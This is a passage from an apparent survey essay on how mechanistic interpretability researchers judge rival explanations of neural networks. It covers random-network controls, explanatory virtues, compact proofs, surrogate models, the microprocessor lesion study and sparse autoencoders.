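Separate research teams have also proposed competing explanations for the same kind of network. The network's task was group multiplication, which means combining two operations into one. For example, there are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and one shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle equivalent to them.

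Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks work by multiplying matrices. A five-by-five table can represent a shuffle of five cards, with a 1 where a card's old place meets its new one and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the tables of two shuffles gives the table of the combined shuffle. The network could then compare this result with the table of each possible answer. The right answer's table matches it on all five cards, while a wrong answer's table matches on at most three. The account also covers other matrices that multiply in the same way, which mathematicians call representations of the group of shuffles.

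In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network sorts shuffles into sets called cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move the first card to third place. To tell whether the combined shuffle belongs to this set, the network only has to check whether the first shuffle puts the first card in the place whose card the second shuffle moves to third. Several such checks together identify the combined shuffle without multiplying matrices.

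The same evidence could support both accounts. One entry in a shuffle's table records whether the shuffle moves the first card to the third place, so both accounts predict that a network's activations will be built from such entries.

Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) returned to these networks and found structure that neither team had described, which let them give a fuller account and partly unify the other two. They tested their account by turning it into a mathematical proof that a given network reaches at least a certain accuracy. If an explanation is correct and complete enough, it should yield such a guarantee with less computation than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Theirs gave a strong guarantee for many of the networks, though not all, and they could not obtain a useful one from either earlier explanation alone. In this case, the disagreement was a sign that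 both earlier accounts were incomplete, and studying the networks further did more to resolve it than a general rule for choosing between explanations would have.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures so many places that some will appear to respond by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

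Interpretability methods have often given plausible results on randomly initialized networks. Maps that highlight the parts of an image important to a network can look just as plausible when its weights are randomized. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to find seemingly interpretable features in random transformers, and probes to recover information from random networks with surprising accuracy. The perfect fits that Sutter and colleagues found in random language models are another example.

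The paper separates four problems that researchers often group together:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the random seed or the sample of data, or, as with the salmon, nobody corrected for the number of comparisons.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
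- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, a researcher shows that a probe can recover a concept and reports that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four and traces it to two sources. The first is underspecification, which mostly affects methods that predict, such as probes. The data are too few or too uniform to single out one of the models that fit them. The remedy is to permit fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity. The second is overdetermination, which mostly affects methods that intervene. The network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to intervene in more ways.

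The paper illustrates overdetermination with a system of two units, A and B. Each copies an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we remove B by setting it to 0, the output is still correct for both inputs, so A alone looks like the whole circuit. By the same test, so does B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help us choose between them, since they are the same size and play identical roles. But if the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the view that only B matters. Setting B to 1 likewise contradicts the view that only A matters, so the circuit must contain both.

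Redundancy could explain some of the 85 perfect circuits for XOR. Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit by removing the rest of the network, so a network with redundant pathways would contain many circuits that pass. Two circuits can both be sufficient, and their descriptions conflict only if each is presented as the complete explanation. But redundancy cannot explain all of their results, because the two XOR formulas both passed interchange interventions, which are a more demanding test. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the pathways.

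### Random networks as a control

A simple safeguard is to run the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. If the original scores T and we analyse B random copies, the probability of doing at least as well by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If a network beats all 20 copies, p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

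*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to IMDB film reviews. The researchers trained probes to recover a review's sentiment from each layer of BERT, and did the same for 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The researchers had averaged the activations over all the words in a review. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so the average contains information about which words appeared. The probes may have learned to score those words, as a bag-of-words model does.

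Two other experiments had more positive results. Probes identified parts of speech more accurately from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies, though this margin was much smaller than the margin over guessing. In a Pythia model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers compared the trained model with a copy that kept its word vectors but had random later layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% by the end of the random layers but rose slightly through the trained ones. The trained layers therefore add some spatial information, but most of what the probe found was already in the word vectors.

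As these examples show, randomizing every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomizing only some layers tests what those layers contribute. But beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. Passing it can show that training produced something that fits the description, but not that a rival description would fit worse. For example, both distributive-law algorithms might beat a random control on the same trained network, and we would still need another way to choose between them.

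### When two interpretations count as one

Some descriptions that seem incompatible may be the same explanation in different words, so a test for equivalence would help. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this idea to test whether two networks share an interpretation, even when that interpretation is unknown.

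The method for comparing two networks starts by making variants of each, for example by altering parts that earlier work found irrelevant to the task. These variants should have the same interpretation as the original. The next step is to measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should resemble its own variants no more closely than it resembles the other network. The resulting score, congruity, is near 1 if this comparison does not distinguish the two networks, and near 0 if each is always closer to its own variants.

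To check the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. They built 100 transformers for each program, with different designs and weights. Congruity was high between transformers that shared a program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. They then compared language models on indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

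The first experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew which program each transformer used and varied the design. GPT-2 and Pythia models differ in many other ways, and the large comparison of recurrent networks showed that networks can cluster by design even when they work similarly. The method for language models also requires someone to have already found the circuit, so that researchers can safely alter everything else. If a network has 85 perfect circuits, which one they choose may affect the answer.

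Even a perfect test of sameness would not rule out most of the competing interpretations, because it would not show which of two different interpretations to believe. Two formulas for XOR may both fit one network, but by Sun and Toneva's definition they are different interpretations if some other network fits only one of them. Their test could still save researchers a great deal of effort by showing that a large model works like a smaller one they already understand.

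### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard, who accept that a network may implement many algorithms, would ask which of those algorithms help us predict what the network will do in new cases. The contrived map in the theorem does not help, because it only lists the answers to known interchanges. A new input would need new entries, which could come only from the algorithm, not from the network. The maps for random language models failed in a similar way when the names changed.

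This standard can favour a description that fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the hierarchical-equality algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. Adding this exception to the algorithm would give a perfect fit, but they suggest the simpler algorithm may explain more, partly because simple algorithms may tend to make better predictions. The simpler algorithm also lets us say the network has misrepresented this pair, which helps explain why its answer is wrong.

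Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that causal descriptions help with prediction. They tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks that involved manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions. One method checks whether the model has computed the key variables of a proposed algorithm, and the other predicts from the values of those variables. Both worked well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

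This supports the view that finding causal variables is worth the effort. However, the comparison was between causal and non-causal features, so it does not show that prediction can decide between two causal accounts that both pass interchange tests. In the XOR network, prediction may help little in choosing between accounts, because there are only four combinations of inputs and all 56 formulas give the same output on each. The two distributive-law algorithms also agree on every possible input.

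Rival algorithms that solve the same task must agree wherever the network is right, so its mistakes are more likely to help tell them apart. If a network computes "q and (p or r)" but gets q wrong, it will fail in a particular set of cases. A network that instead computes "p and q" and "q and r" separately could get only one of them wrong, and would then fail in different cases. To use such mistakes as evidence, researchers have to commit to an algorithm and a map before they see the new cases, because a flexible enough map could fit either pattern afterwards.

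## Criteria for judging and comparing explanations

When two research teams gave different accounts of the card-shuffling networks, researchers had no agreed standard for judging which was better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue from this case that without explicit criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences. They propose a list of virtues for comparing explanations, which applies only to valid ones.

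### Four conditions of validity

In their companion paper on explanatory optimism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation valid in mechanistic interpretability if it is:

- **Model-level.** It concerns the network itself, which outputs probabilities for the next word, and leaves aside the prompts, sampling methods and tools around it. This excludes explaining a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote down.
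- **Ontic.** It refers to real entities in the network. This excludes useful fictions, and their example is a theory that appeals to the hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It traces a chain of causes from input to output without gaps. This excludes correlations, statements of purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) and appeals to general laws alone.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

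The line attractor in the film-review network probably passes, for much the same reasons that it meets the lenient version of 3M. An equation fitted only to a network's outputs would fail. The theorem about class I neurons would also fail if offered alone, because it describes no chain of causes in any particular neuron. The conditions therefore exclude Ross's question about why different systems behave alike. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that work outside their definition can still be useful, and they count an appeal to general laws as a virtue. This is consistent with their definition if the laws supplement a causal chain.

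The four conditions are easy to meet. A record of every calculation the network performs on an input meets them, though it hardly helps anyone understand the network. Both XOR formulas that passed interchange interventions would also meet them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a more demanding goal, *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires an explanation's intermediate values to match the network's activations at every layer. They argue that each network has a single idealised explanation that other explanations should match. But comparing an explanation's values with the activations requires a map between them, and Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm match the network. The definition therefore needs to limit which maps are allowed before anyone can use it to choose between rival explanations.

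### Explanatory virtues

To compare valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Bayesian statistics, the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Carl Hempel, and the physicist David Deutsch. They treat an explanation E as something that assigns probabilities to observations x₁, …, xₙ, such as the labels a network gives to n reviews. Their main virtues are then:

- **Accuracy:** P(x₁, …, xₙ | E), the probability that E gives to the data it was built to fit.
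- **Co-explanation:** log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | E), which measures how much better E predicts the observations together than one at a time.
- **Unification:** the average co-explanation over the data we should expect if E were true.
- **Simplicity:** a low number of entities (parsimony), a short description in bits (conciseness), or a short computer program that generates E (Kolmogorov complexity).
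- **Fruitfulness:** the probability that E gives to data nobody had seen when they proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary:** E is at a local maximum of log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity. No small edit to E improves the balance between accuracy and complexity.

Suppose someone claims that a network gives two reviews the same label, but cannot say which. Under this explanation, each review has a probability of 1/2 of being labeled "positive", and the probability that both are labeled "positive" is also 1/2. If the two labels were independent, that joint probability would be 1/4, so the co-explanation is log₂((1/2)/(1/4)) = 1 bit.

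Deutsch illustrates the last virtue with the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone visits Hades. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but we could replace Demeter with another goddess and keep every prediction. The theory that the earth's axis is tilted is much harder to alter, because each detail affects its predictions. The formula captures this contrast only if a local maximum must be strictly better than its neighbours. Otherwise the myth might also count as a local maximum, because changing the goddess leaves accuracy and complexity the same.

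### Two explanations, measured in bits

The formula can also rank rival explanations. For example, a short explanation of the film-review network might list scores for a few dozen words, take 500 bits to write down and predict 90% of the network's labels. A longer one that adds more words and rules for negation might take 1,000 bits and predict 99%.

If the short explanation gives each label it predicts a probability of 0.9, encoding a label takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits when the prediction is correct and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits when it is wrong. The explanation's score is its length plus the bits for all the labels, and a lower score is better.

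| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 500 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Prediction cost, 1,000 reviews | 469 bits | 81 bits |
| Total, 1,000 reviews | 969 bits | 1,081 bits |
| Total, 2,000 reviews | 1,438 bits | 1,162 bits |

The short explanation scores better on 1,000 reviews and the long one scores better on 2,000, with a tie at about 1,288. In most sciences the supply of data limits the number of observations, but a researcher can run a network on as many reviews as they like. If the network's weights take up a million bits and predict every label, the full list of weights will score better than the long explanation after about 12.4 million reviews. So with enough data, the formula gives the best score to the least intelligible explanation.

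We could avoid this by deciding how many bits of length a given gain in accuracy is worth, but nothing in the network determines that rate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of detail depends on what people want the explanation for. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that we must also choose how to measure precision.

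How to measure complexity is just as unsettled. Conciseness depends on what the reader already knows, which the definition calls the background theory. Someone who has studied dynamical systems can understand the two-word description "line attractor", but anyone else needs several pages. By this measure, a borrowed framework can make an explanation simpler merely because its readers learned the framework elsewhere. Kolmogorov complexity depends less on the reader, but no algorithm can compute it in general. It also changes with the choice of programming language, by an amount that could easily exceed the 500-bit difference between these two explanations.

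The choice of criterion can affect results. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to have few active features, which is a form of parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that when Ayonrinde and others minimised description length instead, they avoided the unwanted splitting of features into ever finer ones and had a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

### Rating the methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the explanatory virtues to assess four methods. One of these, clustering, groups similar inputs or activations and treats a typical member as a guide to the rest. They consider it falsifiable and its simplicity adjustable, but it gives no causal mechanism and is often inaccurate.

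Sparse autoencoders do better on accuracy and simplicity, and they have some co-explanatory power because a single dictionary has to describe every activation in a layer. But researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary, and some features hardly affect the network's output, so one could change those features without spoiling the predictions.

Circuit analysis is causal and falsifiable, but researchers usually study one circuit at a time, with no general principles about which circuits to expect or how they relate. One exception is the pair of attention heads that continue patterns in a prompt, because models seem to reuse this pair for many tasks. The fourth method, compact proofs, does well on these criteria because it scores accuracy and simplicity directly.

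These ratings measure how much weight each *method* gives a virtue. A method can rate well on simplicity and still produce a needlessly complicated explanation, so we can't use the ratings to decide which of two circuits to believe. The virtues also overlap, because the logarithm of accuracy is the sum of co-explanation and another virtue, descriptiveness. Adding up the ratings for all three therefore counts the same success twice.

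Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues, but they do not derive these weights. The case for fruitfulness is the strongest, because an explanation cannot be adjusted in advance to fit data that nobody has seen. Simplicity matters partly as a check on the other virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work on conspiracy theories, which often connect many facts but only through a complicated story. Even together, the virtues may not single out an explanation. For example, none of them gives a reason to prefer one of the two interchangeable units in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* over the other.

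### Compact proofs

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it performs well without testing it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to score explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to write a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the network's weights, and they prove that the true accuracy can never be lower. A good explanation should give a high minimum with little calculation.

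Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. A short explanation of how they work is that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and then copies what it attends to.

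One could ignore this explanation and run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, the network must correctly answer "40" on the input (5, 40, 12, 30) if it does so on all the simpler inputs that keep 40 as the largest number and 30 in last place, and use only 5 or only 12 for any other number. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention rises with a number's size, and treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case.

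| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation sets the unexplained parts of a network to zero or to an average value, whereas the proof in effect sets them to the values that harm performance most. The proof is therefore a severe test of whether an explanation is complete. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation better. This tendency was clearest in one group of proofs, where a measure of fit accounted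 for about 41% of the variation.

The last two rows of the table describe the same networks and take about the same amount of calculation, yet one guarantee is twice the other. The difference comes from a better way to find the minimum of a sum. If two terms depend on the same number, minimising each term separately may give that number two different values, which makes the result too pessimistic. The improved method reduces this error by using the fact that one term hardly changes with its other input. The improvement therefore depends partly on the network and partly on someone thinking to use this fact. A low score can result from a proof that misses such a fact, as well as from a poor explanation.

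A more serious problem is that small errors compound. The attention pattern in these networks is very close to a simple pattern based on size. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind it separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice.

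Compact proofs can still help to compare rival explanations of small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wilson Wu and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare explanations of networks that combine permutations, such as card shuffles, but someone had to write each proof by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove this bottleneck with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. Researchers could apply a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof to any network that has a crosscoder. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The recipe gave meaningful guarantees for single layers of a certain type, but not for the whole model. The error bound at each layer is the previous layer's bound times a factor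 K, plus a new error. If K were 2, ten layers would multiply the initial error bound by 1,024.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, these crosscoders retained 63% of the model performance recovered with all features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty made the full description less faithful to the model, so the descriptions that are easiest to use in a proof may not be the most accurate.

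Other researchers seek narrower guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings only in a small neighbourhood of a given input, and extends this to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits with provable guarantees over a continuous range of inputs, but relies on verification software that is still limited for state-of-the-art models. Compact proofs therefore serve more as an ideal than as a practical test for the largest language models.

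### Explanations as surrogate models

A more pragmatic approach begins with the questions that people want answered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the network in its place. Researchers have to specify three things:

- **A distribution of queries, μ.** These can concern ordinary behaviour ("What label does this review get?") or interventions ("What label would it get if we set this activation to zero?").
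- **A class of admissible explanations, 𝓔.** This could contain circuits, linear probes or lists of word scores, for example.
- **A measure of error, D.** It compares the surrogate's answer with the network's.

The best explanation e in the class has the lowest expected error:

L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

Many familiar scores are special cases of the error L. For example, if the queries are interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as 1, then 1 − L is interchange intervention accuracy. If even the best explanation in a class has a high error, that class is unsuitable. If several explanations share the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

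The choice of queries can reverse a comparison between two explanations. Suppose that a list of word scores gives wrong answers for 5% of ordinary reviews and 40% of reviews with an inserted "not". A second explanation, with a rough rule for negation, gives wrong answers for 7% and 10%. If 95% of the queries concern ordinary reviews, the word scores have the lower error, 6.75% against 7.15%. If half of the queries concern reviews with an inserted "not", the second explanation has the lower error, 8.5% against 22.5%.

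The paper accepts that no choice of queries is correct independently of a purpose, and that researchers could pick queries that favour their preferred explanation. It asks them to disclose their choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption. Once researchers have chosen the queries, which explanation is best becomes a factual question about the network.

People who believe that a network runs one true algorithm can also accept this approach, since they need evidence that singles out that algorithm. But the approach does not by itself distinguish explanations from redescriptions. If all the queries concern inputs and outputs, a phenomenal model could be the best surrogate. To find a mechanism, researchers have to include queries about interventions on internal states. If at least one explanation answers every query perfectly, removing difficult queries cannot help identify a unique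 explanation, because every perfect explanation remains perfect and others may become so.

### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each black or white. Listing them takes 10,000 bits. If the picture consists of regular stripes with 100 misplaced pixels, we can describe the stripes in a sentence and give the position of each misplaced pixel in 14 bits, or 1,400 bits in total for the misplaced pixels. By Dennett's standard the stripes are real, although the picture does not match them exactly. He also allowed that people may find different patterns in the same data, some simpler and some more accurate, and that more than one may be real.

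Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply this idea to language. They think linguistic theory describes real patterns in how people and language models use language, even if neither a brain nor a network contains a circuit that neatly matches a grammatical rule. They compare grammar to belief. Most people believe the moon is not made of cheese, though they may never have thought about it, and probably no single thing in the brain corresponds to that belief. Talking about beliefs still helps us predict what people will do.

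A real pattern in a network's behaviour may therefore fail the ontic and causal-mechanistic conditions. It could still help explain why the network gave a particular answer, as the gas law does for Anna's balloon.

Compression alone is not enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the document it encodes but no easier to understand. They suggest in their second paper that a good explanation should also let people look up one part without unpacking the whole, which a zip file generally does not allow.

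### Can a terabyte have a short explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that the behaviour of a large model can be compressed enough for people to grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, so an explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. They argue that if such compression were possible, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

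They add that a shorter description will omit unusual cases, where many of the dangers are. They also point to disappointing results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Futrell and Mahowald regard this as pessimism about whether complex behaviour can be explained at all. Their counterexample is linguistics, which has found useful generalizations about human language without an account of every neuron. This is a good reply to the claim that complex systems have no short explanations of any kind, but Hendrycks and Hiscott object only to explanations that are both detailed and short. They too recommend starting from higher-level patterns, and compare AI to the weather, which meteorologists study without following each molecule.

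Even Hinton's objection is weaker than it seems, because much of a language model's size may come from what it has memorised. One sentence can explain how to find a number in a telephone directory, even though the directory itself has no short summary. Hinton also assumes that people would already have found a simple rule if one existed. This is doubtful, because researchers recognised the Fourier method that the small transformer used for clock arithmetic only after they had studied the network.

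The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, a one-sentence explanation covers about 8,300 weights and describes nearly all of the networks' behaviour. But proofs that relied heavily on it could guarantee an accuracy of only about 70%. The sentence is enough for someone who wants to know how such a network usually works, but not for someone who needs to rule out rare failures. In the terms of surrogate models, these are different queries, and the second may need a much longer explanation.

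### Explanation and control

Engineers might prefer to judge an explanation by whether it lets them change what a network does. On the interventionist account, explanation and control are closely related, but a 2023 experiment shows that one is possible without the other.

Researchers use causal tracing to try to find where a language model stores a fact. They give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and add noise to the vectors for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations at one layer at a time and see where the answer returns. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works better in the layers that causal tracing identifies. The tracing results gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had not located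 the fact.

A transformer's layers add up their results, so a later layer can outweigh an earlier one. Editing a layer can therefore change the model's output without showing where the original information was stored. Restoring an activation and changing a weight are different interventions, and an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of one may not predict the effect of the other.

Researchers can also often control a model without knowing its mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. They report using it to remove dangerous knowledge from models and to make them more honest and more resistant to attacks, and they conclude that progress on safety does not require mechanistic understanding. That may be right as a claim about engineering, but it does not show that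 the patterns explain how the model produces its answers, just as the new word that shortened Gemma's answers did not show how Gemma controls their length. Control that works in familiar situations may also fail in others. Barez and colleagues think it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

Successful control is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation of a mechanism. An explanation may be correct even if nobody has a tool precise enough to use it, and a crude intervention can produce the desired output by a route the model never normally takes. Control is better evidence when the explanation predicts the effects of each change in advance, including unintended ones. For example, an account of where a model stores the Eiffel Tower's location should predict which edits will make it answer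 "Rome", and whether those edits will also link Rome back to the Eiffel Tower. In GPT-J, they did not.

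## Starting from the network or starting from a theory

Researchers have to propose explanations before they can use criteria to rank them. Some work bottom-up, by taking a network apart and trying to recognise what the pieces do. Others start from a theory of what the network should contain, then look for those things. The best-known warning about the bottom-up approach comes from a study of a computer chip.

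### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran an early Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had used microscope photographs of the silicon to map all 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulator built on this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. No neuroscientist has data this complete about a brain. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

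Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor running three video games, much as neuroscientists study brain lesions. Roughly 1,560 of the removals stopped all three games, and about as many stopped none. Some of the others stopped only one game. The transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, and Donkey Kong happened to be the only game that depended on them, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors.

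Other methods gave similar results. Some transistors seemed to be "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their connection with brightness is very indirect. A search for the few patterns that best summarise the chip's activity did find its clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. But people would recognise a clock signal only if they already knew that processors have clocks.

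An engineer would explain that the chip's transistors form logic gates, that the gates form adders and registers (which hold numbers), and that these carry out a program's instructions. None of the methods produced an explanation like this, so complete data was not enough. The lesion study even meets the interventionist's basic requirement, because removing the transistor does stop Donkey Kong. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" is still wrong, and testing a fourth game would probably have shown this.

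The lesson carries over to neural networks only in part. Engineers built the 6502 out of gates and registers, so a vocabulary that fits it was bound to exist. Nobody designed a trained network that way, so it may have no such vocabulary. Interpretability researchers can also write any input and use better tools than Jonas and Kording allowed themselves. For example, an interchange intervention that swapped a register's contents between two runs would reveal much more about the register than destroying it.

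### The theory inside a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders look like a way of letting the network choose its own concepts, since nobody supplies a list of features. But researchers train an autoencoder to minimise a quantity such as

‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the activation vector h, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Together they encode the assumption that h is a sum of directions, only a few of which are present on any given input. The procedure returns a dictionary whether or not this assumption is true, which is one reason it also finds nameable features in random networks.

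The assumption comes from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other than it has dimensions. A network could use one of these directions for each feature, with a little interference between features, and each neuron would then respond to a mixture of features.

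The penalty on z can distort the result in a way researchers call feature absorption. Suppose a model has one direction for "begins with L" and another for "lion". An accurate description of the word "lion" would use both, but the penalty is lower if the description uses a single direction that combines them and leaves "begins with L" switched off. Someone reading the dictionary would then find a feature for words that begin with L, with an unexplained exception for "lion".

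In November 2026, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenged the other assumption, linearity. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that makes common language models do four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. If a vector's direction stood for one concept and its length for the concept's intensity, applying it more strongly should produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that steer towards separate tasks individually but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

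These vectors show that a vector's success at one strength is poor evidence of what it will do at another. But they came from a deliberate search, so they do not show that models ordinarily store concepts this way, and Hewitt grants that linear probes and additive steering work well.

### Inherited concepts

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, traces these assumptions to computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. Sharkey argues that the field inherited a paradigm from them, meaning a shared set of concepts, methods and standards, although many people in the field think it is too young to have one. The inherited ideas include that networks represent things, that one representation can spread over many neurons and that several representations can share the same neurons. Many of the field's methods also came from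 this earlier work. Researchers who look for the inputs that most excite a unit are doing what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959 with cells in the visual system. Ablation corresponds to burning or cooling part of a brain, and sparse coding dates from work on vision in the 1990s.

Sharkey regrets the inheritance, because computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress. The post then lists anomalies, the problems that pile up when a paradigm gets into trouble:

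- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features need several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a ring. There is no general way to tell where such a feature begins and ends.
- The theory does not explain why features have the geometric arrangement they do.
- Small dictionaries miss features, while the features in large ones turn out to be divisible.
- As dictionaries grow, features split into narrower ones or absorb one another, which suggests that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise.
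- It is unclear what it means for one representation to span several layers or attention heads.
- Autoencoders have had mixed results on practical tasks.

Adam Shai, who studies how networks represent beliefs about their input, agreed with much of this in a comment under the post, but thought the problem was more fundamental. Shai argued that researchers lack the right framework for understanding brains. Shai saw weak evidence for this in artificial networks, where experiments are easy but the approach inherited from neuroscience has still made limited progress. Sharkey replied that slow progress in neuroscience is no reason to look for a radically different framework, because a better one could just as well be close to the current one.

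### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Sharkey's own suggestion is parameter decomposition, which takes apart the weights instead of the activations. If θ is the list of all the network's weights, the method looks for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

A network should not need all its mechanisms at the same time. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should make no difference to a prompt about tax law. Infinitely many sets of components add up to θ, so the method narrows them down with three aims:

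- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** Reproducing the network's behaviour on the training data takes as few of them as possible.
- **Simplicity.** Each component involves as little machinery as possible.

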